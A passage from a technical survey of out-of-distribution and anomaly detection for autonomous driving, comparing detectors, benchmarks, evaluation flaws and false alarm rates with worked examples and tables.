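| City, rain | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highway, sunshine | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Highway, rain | 0.77 | 0.92 |

With detected boxes, the method ranked about one in three pairs of frames in the wrong order. Using true boxes removed over a third of these errors, so finding the vehicles is a large part of the problem. In heavy rain, the object detector sometimes missed the lead car, and the braking then received no score. The differences between conditions are hard to interpret because each condition has only a few of the 13 scenarios.

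Bogdoll and colleagues also varied the two weights. AUROC was 0.791 with the flow error alone and 0.692 with the image prediction error alone. Combining them gave no improvement. This may be because the lead car's width changes little between frames, which leaves little room for error in the predicted image, while the flow measures the motion directly. However, the flow autoencoder reached only 0.675 when tested by itself, before the two networks were trained together, so the predictor may still have helped during training.

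The method can also mark which pixels are anomalous. With OOD pixels as the positive class, its false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) was 2.6% over all conditions with detected boxes. On rainy highways with true boxes, it was 99.3%, even though that condition had the best AUROC in the table. Every pixel outside a box scores zero. If more than 5% of the anomalous pixels also score close to zero, the threshold must drop close to zero to find 95% of them, and the detector then flags nearly the whole image.

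Many of the false alarms came from lead cars that were turning. A turn is harmless, but it also changes a car's shape and motion in the image.

### Separate detectors for scenes, interactions and behaviour

*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* presents Xen, a system that uses real footage from DoTA, a collection of dashcam videos that each contain one accident or similar event. Xen was trained on the frames before the event in 3,275 videos and tested on 1,490 other videos. The training used only normal driving, but someone had to mark where each event began.

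Xen has three detectors, which its developers call experts:

- The scene expert predicts the next frame from the previous four. It also reconstructs a map of the scene's depth and motion, because a car that slides slowly into the one ahead remains predictable from frame to frame. What gives the slide away is that the other car is unusually close and getting closer.
- The interaction expert reconstructs how two other road users move relative to each other over three frames, for up to 20 of the closest pairs.
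- The behaviour expert predicts where each road user will be over the next ten frames, which is one second of video.

The behaviour expert measures how much its predictions differ from one another, not how wrong they are. By the time a frame arrives, the expert has made ten predictions of where each object would be in it, and the score is the spread of those predictions divided by the object's height in the image. In the braking example, a prediction made just as the braking starts puts the lead car's width one second later at 90 pixels. A prediction for the same moment, made half a second later from the gap's closing speed at that point, gives 106 pixels. The two differ because the car's motion changed in between. Dividing by height matters because distant objects move less in the image. Without this division, the AUROC of the behaviour expert alone fell from 0.684 to 0.667.

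The scene expert supplies two scores and the others one each. Xen rescales each score using its average and spread on normal footage, then combines all four with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Each score serves as a measurement of how likely one kind of anomaly is, and the final score is essentially the average of the four estimates. With the published settings, the filter soon settles into moving each estimate about 27% of the way towards each new measurement. If one score jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there, its estimate reaches about 2.4 after three frames. This smoothing suppresses brief false alarms but delays detection slightly. Averaging also weakens the response when only one of the four scores rises during the braking, because the final score then rises by just a quarter as much.

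The table gives the frame-level AUROC as the experts are added. The baseline combines frame prediction with an earlier method for predicting where objects will move.

| Detector | All events | Own car involved | Only others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.684 | 0.734 | 0.613 |
| Scene expert | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| Scene and interaction experts | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.691 |
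| All three experts | 0.751 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

The scene expert was nearly sufficient on its own for events involving the car with the camera. The other two experts helped mostly with events between other road users, which take up less of the image. A small part of Xen's lead in the figures above comes from a filter that assumes each video starts normally, which is true of this collection. Without that assumption, the full system reached 0.744.

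This second version scored 0.802 on collisions with a vehicle moving or waiting ahead, the closest match to the braking example, compared with 0.764 for the best earlier method. Sudden movements of the camera car, such as a sharp lane change, caused false alarms because Xen doesn't receive the car's speed or steering and so cannot distinguish the car's own motion from something happening outside.

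The evaluation also corrects a common flaw in video studies, which often rescale each video's scores to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them. Suppose one video has scores of 0.3 and 0.5 for its normal frames and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 for its anomalous ones, and another has 1.2 and 1.0 for normal frames and 1.6, 2.0 and 1.8 for anomalous ones. If each video is rescaled separately, the pooled scores have a perfect AUROC of 1. On the original scale, the first video's anomalous frames score lower than the second video's normal frames, and the AUROC is 0.75. A car cannot rescale its scores this way because it would need to know the highest score of the drive in advance.

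### World models

A world model is a network that compresses sensor data into an internal state, predicts how that state will change, and turns the prediction back into images or lidar scans. It also receives the car's own planned actions, so in the braking example it has the information to distinguish whether the gap is closing because the lead car is slowing down or because the following car is speeding up.

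Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a world model trained on unlabelled camera and lidar data from CARLA, all of it normal driving. Bogdoll, Ollick and colleagues (2024), in *UMAD*, use this model as a detector with two kinds of score. The visual difference compares the current camera image with the model's reconstruction of it, as in other reconstruction methods. The temporal difference compares the reconstruction x̂ₜ with n predictions that the model made earlier for the same moment:

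Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₋ᵢ − x̂ₜ|

When the lead car brakes, the earlier predictions should show it further away than the current reconstruction does, so the pixels around the car should differ. The idea resembles Xen's behaviour expert, but it covers the whole image and does not depend on an object detector.

UMAD was tested on 16 AnoVox scenarios with unfamiliar objects, such as animals, standing on the road. The test did not include braking. The table gives pixel-level results with OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve, much as AUPRC does. MNAD is an autoencoder from surveillance research.

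| Score | Average precision | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAD | 0.064 | 89.6% | 0.62 |
| World model, squared error | 0.070 | 78.5% | 0.61 |
| World model, perceptual difference | 0.109 | 32.9% | 0.80 |
| World model, temporal difference | 0.041 | 73.4% | 0.53 |
| Perceptual difference, averaged over each object | 0.189 | 56.7% | 0.65 |

The temporal difference performed close to chance. If the world model never learned to generate a cow, the cow may be missing from both the predictions and the reconstruction, so comparing them would not reveal it. The result is therefore weak evidence about braking, where a familiar object moves in an unfamiliar way. Testing braking would also require a higher frame rate, because the model received one frame per second. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 50 km/h stops in 1.7 seconds, which spans only about two frames.

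The best visual score was the perceptual difference, which compares images by their features in a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than by raw colour. With plain squared error, the world model was only slightly better than MNAD, even though MNAD was trained on just 1% of the same frames. Much of the improvement therefore came from the perceptual comparison rather than the world model. Bogdoll and colleagues report that reconstruction quality fluctuated strongly, which affected detection.

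In the dissertation, Bogdoll uses the world model for unfamiliar objects and the adapted HF2-VAD for the braking scenarios, but does not test whether a world model would detect the braking better.

### Testing whether a clip moves normally

A detector can also learn what normal motion looks like without predicting images. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on short windows of normal frames to identify how each window has been altered in time, for instance by playing it backwards or at a higher speed. The network should do this well for familiar motion and badly for unfamiliar motion, so its classification loss can serve as the OOD score. For example, it might mistake hard braking for gentle braking played at double speed.

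The method converts this loss into a p-value by comparing it with the losses on m normal windows kept out of training:

p = (1 + number of normal windows with at least this loss) / (m + 1)

If four of the 99 held-out normal windows have a loss at least as high as the new window's, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A detector that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05 flags no more than 5% of normal windows on average, if the new normal windows come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This approach, called conformal detection, limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of novel scenarios.

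One window gives weak evidence, so the method tests it several times and combines the n results with Fisher's method. If r is the product of the p-values, the combined p-value is

r · Σₖ (−log r)ᵏ / k!, with k running from 0 to n − 1

Three tests of the braking window might give p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Their product is 0.001 and the combined p-value is 0.032, so three results that are borderline or weaker together raise an alarm at the 0.05 level. The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Three copies of one test with a p-value of 0.10 should still give 0.10 when combined, but the formula would again give 0.032. Frames from the same second of driving have a lot in common, so the guarantee depends on how the method obtains its separate tests.

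### Searching recordings with language

In *Towards explainable, safe autonomous driving with language embeddings for novelty identification and active learning*, Greer and Trivedi (2024) look for novel scenes in recordings that a fleet has already collected. According to *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), the method represents each scene with a vision-language model and selects unusual scenes for people to label. Greer and Trivedi turn scenes into vectors with CLIP, then cluster similar scenes, which requires no labels. They tested this on real footage from a vehicle and roadside cameras, and generated text explaining what set the novel scenes apart.

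The vectors can reflect differences in meaning that pixel errors miss, and a person can check the explanations. But CLIP represents single images, and each image of the braking car resembles thousands of others of a car ahead with its brake lights on. To detect the braking, the model would have to describe the whole clip, for example as "the car ahead stops abruptly". Even then, the description would differ by only a few words from one of a car stopping at a red light.

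### What staged and recorded hazards can test

AnoVox tests whether a detector notices something absent from its training data. Bogdoll and colleagues define normal as whatever the training data covers, including the sensors, the car's own driving style, the places and weather it has seen, and the behaviour of other road users. They generate the data themselves, so they can enforce this definition, and they removed training scenarios in which other vehicles slowed down sharply. They could not be as sure of footage recorded by a fleet, which would certainly contain some unlabelled anomalies.

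Sudden braking is the only temporal anomaly in AnoVox, because staging each additional type takes considerable work. A detector could therefore score well on the dataset's temporal anomalies by responding to any car that quickly gets larger in the image, even if it can't recognise a car that drives the wrong way or cuts across a lane.

SDAC, another dataset made in CARLA, covers a wider range of scenarios. In *SDAC*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues recorded clips of about ten seconds in seven patterns, including a lead car that brakes suddenly, a vehicle that runs a red light, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus. For each pattern, they searched for combinations of speeds and distances that lead to danger. They count a scenario as anomalous if it could lead to a collision, whether or not it appears in the training data. SDAC's normal data are separate images (1,861 for training), so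 a model cannot learn from them how traffic usually moves. A test of novelty would need normal video from another source.

COOOL (Challenge of Out-of-Label) contains over 200 dashcam videos with labels for every frame. Its hazards are real and include kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Participants in the first challenge had to detect when the driver reacted, identify the hazard and describe it in words. The driver's reaction is a useful reference because an alarm after it would have come too late to help that driver. As Bogdoll notes, COOOL has no training set of normal driving, so whether a hazard is OOD depends on the model under test. In the second challenge, AlShami and colleagues use about 700 videos from three collections and ask participants to estimate the time until the hazard and write a report of the incident.

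Staged anomalies are probably easier to detect than real ones in some respects. Simulated cars follow a few fixed rules, so normal braking varies little and a hard stop stands out. Human drivers brake gently, firmly and sometimes late for no visible reason, and a model trained on them has to treat all of this as normal. Simulated images also lack some of the noise, blur and clutter of real video. Xen's higher AUROC on real footage is consistent with this, because its videos show many kinds of accidents, some of which shake the camera or fill the image.

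### Rare, dangerous and unfamiliar

Bogdoll and colleagues call sudden braking a very typical scenario in everyday traffic. It is unfamiliar in AnoVox only because they removed it from the training data.

Suppose a fleet records ten million kilometres and a lead car brakes hard once every thousand kilometres. Hard braking is rare, but the recordings contain 10,000 examples, probably enough for a model to learn how such a stop unfolds. Developers may also collect near-collisions on purpose because they want the car to handle them well. A detector based on prediction error would then give the braking a low score. The low score would be correct because the scenario is in-distribution, but the braking would be just as dangerous.

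Whether a manoeuvre counts as an anomaly depends on the dataset's definition. In DoTA, an anomaly begins when an accident has become inevitable. If a driver brakes hard earlier in the video and nothing happens, those frames count as normal and Xen trains on them. AnoVox would label the same manoeuvre as an anomaly.

Unfamiliar behaviour can also be harmless. When an obstacle blocks a lane in AnoVox, the simulator reroutes other cars and switches them to a different driving program, whose behaviour is missing from the training data. Bogdoll and colleagues label these cars separately so that an evaluation can leave them out.

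A vehicle can measure the danger from the braking car directly. One second after the braking starts, the gap is 16 metres and closing at 8 metres per second, so the cars will collide in two seconds if neither changes speed. This calculation does not depend on whether the training data included a hard stop.

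## How well do the results hold across datasets and kinds of novelty?

Results only partly carry over from one dataset to another. Detectors that measure distances between features do well on several kinds of altered image, but the ranking of detectors on unknown objects changes with the benchmark and with which part of the image researchers score. A high score can also reflect how researchers built the test, for example by pasting in the unfamiliar objects.

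### Artificial weather and attacks

A benchmark presented in April 2026 at AST, a software-testing conference, covers nine OOD detectors for driving images from simulated and real roads. The detectors are reconstruction-based, density-based, distance-based, or based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train against a discriminator, as ALOCC and GPND do. The researchers created unfamiliar inputs by applying three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes calculated to make a network fail, to ordinary images.

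Distance-based detectors gave the best and steadiest results across datasets and alterations, and density-based ones came close. Reconstruction-based and GAN-based detectors fluctuated more. This partly agrees with Kratz's smaller comparison, in which Deep SVDD, a distance-based detector, held up better on real roads than ALOCC and GPND. But plain reconstruction error did best on the real downtown, so a detector's family is only a rough guide to its performance.

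The AST benchmark tests only covariate shift, with no unknown objects or unfamiliar behaviour. Because it alters the same images, a detector can't succeed by recognising a different city. The detector may still recognise the added effect itself, and Keser and colleagues' best detector did much better on synthetic rain than on real rain.

### What the object benchmarks contain

Most evidence on unknown objects comes from Lost and Found, Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan and a small older dataset, RoadAnomaly. All four require an OOD score for every pixel, and an unknown object is generally one outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. In the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the target is instead anything on the road that is not drivable surface. The dataset sizes below come from Shoeb and colleagues and from *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*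 (Yan and Elger, 2026).

| Test set | Images | Unfamiliar objects | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, without known classes | 1,043 | Small hazards on the road, in seven categories | Much like Cityscapes |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 100 for validation | Hazards from Lost and Found | Much like Cityscapes |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 for validation | Objects cut from Pascal VOC photographs | Cityscapes itself |
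| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100, plus 10 for validation | Objects of any size, anywhere in the image | Widely varied |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327, plus 30 for validation | 31 different obstacles on the road | Varied, with night and snow |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Animals, rocks and debris | Internet images from various camera heights |

Some unknown objects don't affect the score. In one image from the anomaly track, a carriage and its horses are the anomaly, but the annotators excluded a chair and some parasols in the background.

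The usual measures are average precision and FPR95, with OOD pixels as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged. SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole patches. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false patches, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A detector that finds eight of ten obstacles and adds four false patches scores 16/22, or 0.73. The benchmark averages this score over several thresholds for how closely a patch must fit the obstacle. It also discards predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that this hides scattered false alarms and can remove correct detections of small debris.

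### Standings in 2026

The table gives average precision followed by FPR95. Most of the figures come from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for its own detector, VL-Anomaly, and most of the figures for softmax confidence. The Fishyscapes results for PEBAL, Maskomaly and softmax confidence come from Yan and Elger.

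| Detector | Auxiliary outliers | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | Yes | 0.966 / 2.5% | 0.906 / 0.1% | 0.941 / 4.0% | 0.778 / 11.6% |
| UNO | Yes | 0.963 / 2.0% | 0.932 / 0.2% | 0.885 / 7.4% | 0.748 / 2.7% |
| UEM | Yes | 0.956 / 4.7% | 0.944 / 0.1% | 0.929 / 9.0% | – |
| VL-Anomaly | Yes | 0.951 / 3.5% | 0.910 / 0.6% | 0.792 / 12.9% | – |
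| PEBAL | Yes | 0.491 / 40.8% | 0.050 / 12.7% | 0.451 / 44.6% | 0.588 / 4.8% |
| Maskomaly | No | 0.934 / 6.9% | – | 0.808 / 12.0% | 0.172 / 35.7% |
| PixOOD | No | 0.689 / 54.3% | 0.889 / 0.3% | 0.964 / 4.3% | 0.936 / 0.5% |
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.280 / 72.0% | 0.157 / 16.6% | 0.157 / 71.4% | 0.060 / 45.6% |

Detectors trained with auxiliary outliers lead both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. MultiShiftSeg, which is not in the table, has the highest average precision on the obstacle track, 0.953. PixOOD, which is trained without auxiliary outliers, leads on RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes Lost & Found. It also ranked first on Lost and Found in July 2026, according to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026).

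PixOOD divides the image into patches and describes each one with DINOv2 features. For every known class c it stores 1,000 typical feature vectors. It then computes two numbers for a new patch, a raw score for the class and the distance to the nearest stored vector, and combines them into a ratio r that is high when the patch resembles the class. The OOD score is

s = 1 − max F_c(r)

where F_c(r) is the share of the class's training patches with a ratio no higher than r, and the maximum runs over the classes. If a patch lies at the 2nd percentile for road and lower for every other class, its score is 0.98.

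Mu and colleagues argue that objects taken from photo collections teach a detector to find unusual textures. To train LARAD, they therefore moved objects such as bins from the roadside onto the road in more than 6,000 Cityscapes images, and used these images alongside conventional synthetic anomalies. LARAD does best on the anomaly track but trails PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. They attribute this gap to LARAD's reliance on scene layout when obstacles are tiny.

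The ranking of detectors also changes with the measure. In the obstacle-track results that Shoeb and colleagues collected in 2025, RbA had the highest average precision, 0.951, but an F1 of only 0.57. LR, a detector that works with whole masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), had an average precision of 0.920 and the highest F1, 0.78.

### On the road and beside it

PixOOD scores 0.964 on RoadAnomaly but only 0.689 on the anomaly track, although both contain large, varied objects. JSRNet, an older detector by some of the same researchers, also scores much lower on the anomaly track, with 0.336 against 0.944 on RoadAnomaly in He and colleagues' table. This may be because both detectors' RoadAnomaly scores cover only the road, whereas anomalies on the anomaly track can appear anywhere in the image.

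De Martino and colleagues measured how much results on Lost and Found depend on which part of the image is scored. The standard score covers only the road and sidewalk. When they scored the whole frame instead, the average precision of a smaller version of PixOOD fell from 0.875 to 0.002, and its FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. Ranking pixels at random gives an average precision equal to the share of OOD pixels, which would be 0.001 if the only OOD object were a box covering a thousandth of the image.

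This collapse is surprising, because buildings, vegetation and sky are all classes in PixOOD's training data. It may also be unusually severe. De Martino and colleagues retrained the detector on railway images and tested it on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway scenes with obstacles added by augmented reality. Again with the whole frame counted, it reached 0.44 with an FPR95 of 30%, which is poor by the standards of the road benchmarks but far above chance.

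The gains from VL-Anomaly also depend on the track. This method, by He and colleagues, uses CLIP to compare image features with text descriptions of the known classes, which is meant to suppress false alarms in sky and vegetation. Compared with Mask2Anomaly, an earlier detector, it cut FPR95 from 14.6% to 3.5% on the anomaly track. On the obstacle track, which evaluates only the road, FPR95 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

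If only the road counts, a system can do well by outlining the road and treating any gap as an obstacle. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, do this with SAM 2, a general segmentation model. They mark three points low in the image as road and two points higher up as background. If ℓ is the model's raw score for road at a pixel, the OOD score is

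s = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ))

A raw score of 4 gives 0.02, and a raw score of −4 gives 0.98. A second model estimates depth, and the method drops any patch whose depth matches the surrounding road. This removes manhole covers and lane markings, and would probably remove a thin metal plate too.

Varghese and colleagues report strong results on road-centred benchmarks without training on any anomalies. Outside the road area, however, the SAM 2 score cannot tell a deer from a tree, because neither is road. Shoeb and colleagues leave open whether outlining the road first is better than giving the segmentation network its own OOD detection.

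### Cameras and cities

A whole-image detector may succeed on the Indian Driving Dataset just by recognising the camera. No driving study appears to have measured this by swapping cameras, and the closest control is Keser and colleagues' ACDC test.

In pixel-level tests, a new camera or city has the opposite effect. A change of camera affects the obstacle and the road around it alike, so it doesn't reveal which pixels are OOD. The detector may also flag the road if it looks unfamiliar. Shoeb and colleagues list results for many detectors on Lost and Found, which resembles Cityscapes, and on the obstacle track, which does not. The table again gives average precision and FPR95.

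| Detector | Auxiliary outliers | Lost and Found | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | No | 0.617 / 10.4% | 0.008 / 46.4% |
| Gradient norms (PGN) | No | 0.693 / 9.8% | 0.165 / 19.7% |
| JSRNet | No | 0.742 / 6.6% | 0.281 / 28.9% |
| PixOOD | No | 0.851 / 4.5% | 0.889 / 0.3% |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 0.787 / 2.1% | 0.871 / 0.2% |
| RbA | Yes | 0.793 / 22.6% | 0.951 / 0.1% |

Embedding density fits a normalising flow to the features of a segmentation network. It finds obstacles fairly well on familiar-looking roads but is almost useless on the obstacle track, which includes night and snow scenes. *Fishyscapes* (2019) had already warned that changes in appearance can mislead both feature-based and other detectors. The detectors that held up were either trained with outliers or, like PixOOD, used features from a large pretrained model. The obstacles also differ between the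 two sets, so appearance probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

### Pasted objects and tuned settings

Fishyscapes allows a fairly direct check on whether outlier exposure teaches a detector to recognise pasted objects. Its two sets, Static and Lost & Found, both have surroundings like those of Cityscapes, but the objects in Static are pasted in, while those in Lost & Found were really on the road. In the comparison by Yan and Elger, outlier exposure had an advantage only on Static, where the best average precision was 0.95 with it and 0.66 without. On Lost & Found, the best was 0.71 with it and 0.75 without.

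Yan and Elger's own method scores highest, at 0.75. It looks for gaps in the road and uses CLIP to discard those that show known objects. Without extra text prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road", it scores 0.67, slightly below the best detectors trained with outliers.

PEBAL, which trains on pasted objects, has an average precision of 0.92 on Static but 0.05 on the obstacle track. UNO and UEM also train with outliers and do well on the obstacle track, so pasting alone doesn't explain PEBAL's low score there.

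Detectors trained without outliers can still depend on examples of anomalies. Maskomaly builds on Mask2Former, a segmentation network with 100 queries that each propose a mask and a class. It gives a high score to pixels that no confident mask covers and to pixels covered by four queries, which its developers chose by checking which ones responded to anomalies. STUD's small lead on nuImages also depended on settings chosen with the test images.

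Thresholds raise a similar problem. Both SegmentMeIfYouCan and the study by Genilotti and colleagues report F1 at the threshold that works best on their labelled test data, but a car has no labels for choosing that threshold. A high F1 at the best threshold can also hide a high false positive rate. On Lost and Found, LR has the best F1 in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, 0.73, but its FPR95 is 100%. SAM creates masks only where it receives a prompt, so some obstacles probably get no mask and the lowest possible score. Finding 95% of the obstacle pixels then means flagging the entire road.

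No study seems to have measured how far F1 on these benchmarks falls when developers set the threshold from ordinary driving alone.

### Objects that the model has already seen

In these benchmarks, an "unknown" object is one outside the Cityscapes classes, but its class may still appear in a detector's other training data. COCO, the usual source of borrowed outliers, includes every class in Pascal VOC, the source of the objects in Static. A detector may therefore have trained on pasted dogs and sheep before being tested on the same kinds of objects. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether such objects are still OOD for a model that has trained on them.

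Detectors that don't use borrowed outliers also have this problem if they use DINOv2, CLIP or SAM 2, because the huge image collections used to train those models almost certainly include deer, suitcases and tree stumps. A deer is still OOD for a perception model that lacks a class for it, and a detector that recognises deer is useful. But its score may overstate how well it would detect something that appeared after the pretraining, such as a new type of delivery vehicle.

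A direct test would remove the benchmark's objects from the pretraining images, retrain the encoder and compare the results. There appears to be no published test of this kind for driving, perhaps because it would cost so much. Keser and colleagues found that broader pretraining helped most with unfamiliar objects. Earlier exposure to those objects could explain this, but so could features that were simply better.

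### Small test sets

The validation sets of SegmentMeIfYouCan have only 10 and 30 images. Yan and Elger report results on these, while He and colleagues list results for several of the same detectors on the larger test sets. The table compares the average precision from both, which gives an idea of how unstable results on the small sets are.

| Detector | Anomaly track, 10 images | Anomaly track, 100 images | Obstacle track, 30 images | Obstacle track, 327 images |
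|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized Entropy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| SynBoost | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DenseHybrid | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| PEBAL | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Standardized max logits | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On 10 images, SynBoost is better than DenseHybrid and softmax confidence is better than standardized max logits, but both rankings reverse on 100 images. Different versions of the detectors may explain part of the difference, but changes of 0.1 to 0.3 are much larger than the gap of 0.003 between LARAD and UNO at the top of the anomaly track.

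Published tables sometimes mix results from validation images and hidden test images. Mask2Anomaly has an average precision of 0.69 on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, but Mu and colleagues list it at 0.46, which is probably its score on the hidden test images. Their figure for RbA, however, matches the one Yan and Elger give for the validation images. Rerunning a method can also change its result. On RoadAnomaly, Maskomaly has an average precision of 0.81 in Mu and colleagues' table and 0.73 in Yan and Elger's reproduction.

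Large objects reduce the effective size of a small test set, because researchers usually pool the pixels of all the images before computing average precision. A cow that covers 400,000 pixels then counts as much as 200 boxes of 2,000 pixels each, so a few close-up animals could determine the result on a set of 60 images.

### Near and far cases

An object that looks nothing like the training data should be easier to flag than one that resembles a known class. Several experiments support this, although most don't use road scenes. SAL missed far more unfamiliar images when they came from other classes in the same dataset than when they came from different datasets, and STUD did worse on driving images than on everyday photographs.

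Montoya and colleagues built near, far and farther test sets, named for their distance from the known classes. They used near and far sets for a detector trained on Pascal VOC's everyday photographs, and farther sets for one trained on BDD100K's driving images. The driving part of the comparison therefore lacks the near cases that matter on a road, such as a mobility scooter that a detector could mistake for a bicycle.

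Familiar objects in the wrong place are even closer to the training data. A traffic cone looks the same whether it is harmless at the kerb or a hazard in the lane. LARAD was trained for this situation, and the obstacle track is the benchmark that comes closest to testing it. However, LARAD's average precision on that track, 0.906, is lower than that of UNO and UEM, which had no such training. Most obstacles in that test are unusual objects, so a detector can find them by appearance alone. Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing benchmarks saturated and their scenes too simple, mainly because researchers have to record hazards safely. They call for new datasets in which unknown objects move or are partly hidden.

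## What is an alarm worth to the vehicle?

An alarm is worth acting on if the harm it helps to avoid outweighs the harm caused by responding to false alarms. Unfamiliar scenes are rare on most roads, so even a detector with excellent benchmark results may raise hundreds of false alarms for every true one. An alarm is also worth little if it comes too late for the car to respond, or if perception was already working well.

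### How many alarms are true

Suppose a monitor scores ten camera frames a second and its threshold accepts 95% of familiar frames. In an hour it scores 36,000 frames, nearly all of them familiar, and wrongly flags about 1,800. Suppose also that one frame in 10,000 is novel and that the monitor catches 84% of those, the share of real obstacle images that Keser and colleagues' best monitor caught at the same threshold. An average hour then contains 3.6 novel frames, and the monitor flags about three of them. About one in 600 of its alarms is therefore true.

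If π is the share of frames that are novel, d the share of novel frames caught and f the share of familiar frames flagged, the share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In a test set with equal numbers of familiar and novel frames, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, with the difference due entirely to the change in π.

These rates are illustrative. The share of novel frames, assumed here to be one in 10,000, will differ between a motorway and a street full of roadworks. The calculation also counts single frames, but alarms tend to come in runs. If a typical cause of false alarms, such as a low sun, lasts 30 seconds, the 1,800 flagged frames amount to six episodes an hour. Novel frames come in runs too. If an unfamiliar object stays in view for three seconds, one novel frame in 10,000 means one such object about every eight hours. The car would then have about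 50 false episodes for every unfamiliar object, still far too many for it to brake hard at each alarm.

### Stricter thresholds

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more novel frames. We can roughly estimate how many more by assuming that the scores of familiar and novel frames follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the threshold with a 5% false alarm rate catches 84% of novel frames. These curves have an AUROC of 0.97, close to the 0.95 that Keser and colleagues measured on the obstacle images.

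| Familiar frames flagged | False alarms per hour | Novel frames caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 84% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 360 | 62% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 14% | 12% |

At the strictest setting, one alarm in eight is true, but the monitor misses six out of seven novel frames. A real detector could do better or worse, because the result depends on the extreme ends of the two curves, where there is little data. The familiar test set has only 500 Cityscapes images, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.2%. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.01% to within about a tenth of its value would require around a million independent familiar frames, or at least 28 hours of recording at ten frames a second.

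The false alarm rate can also drift once the monitor is in use. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots controlled by a vision-language model. One monitor's threshold was set on validation data to give a 5% false alarm rate, but the rate in use was 26.5%. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found less of a problem in simulated driving. The thresholds of its failure monitors were fixed on one set of routes, and on new routes the monitors flagged between 2.7% and 6.4% of the frames that did not precede a failure. However, all the routes came from the same simulator, so this was an easier test than moving from one real city to another.

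### Pooling over time

A monitor can also require several suspicious frames in a row before it raises an alarm. If frames were independent, three familiar frames in a row would have a 0.05³ chance, or one in 8,000, of all exceeding the 5% threshold. That would cut false alarms from 1,800 an hour to between four and five. Three novel frames in a row would have a 0.84³ chance, or 59%, of all exceeding it, and an object that stays in view for 30 frames would give the monitor many chances to detect it.

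In practice the gain is smaller, because a low sun that raises the score of one frame raises the next 300 as well. Pooling removes brief errors, such as those from a single blurred frame, but leaves most false alarms that have a lasting cause. Likewise, a pallet that looks like a patch of road in one frame probably looks like one in the next. Pooling also takes time, and at 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres in one second.

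Counting whole encounters instead of frames gives a more useful false alarm rate. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) does this for a system that predicts when another vehicle will change lanes. A vehicle that keeps its lane counts as one false alarm if its score crosses the threshold even once, and the threshold is the lowest at which no more than 5% of these vehicles do so. This is much stricter than allowing false alarms in 5% of frames, which would produce an alarm for almost every vehicle if each had 100 independent frames. The study also measures warning time in two ways, from the first crossing of the threshold and from the point after which the score stays above it. A car that responds to the first crossing has more time to act, but it also responds when the score crosses the threshold only briefly.

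*BATON* (2026) fixes the number of false alarms per hour of driving. Its models predict when control will pass between a driver and an automated system, so the results do not measure novelty detection, but they show how hard it is to catch events under such a limit. With one false alarm an hour, the best listed models caught 28% of events in the easiest of three tasks, 7% in the second and 2% in the hardest.

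### Are unfamiliar inputs the ones that perception gets wrong?

A true novelty alarm may be unnecessary, because perception can work well on an unfamiliar scene. Keser and colleagues tested how familiarity relates to segmentation performance, using networks trained on Cityscapes and applied to the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the Indian images by familiarity, using their Grounding DINO encoder with a normalising flow, and kept only the most familiar. The table gives mean intersection over union (mIoU), a score out of 100. The score for each class is the number of pixels the network labels correctly, divided by the number that have this class in either the true labels or the network's output. mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes.

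| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
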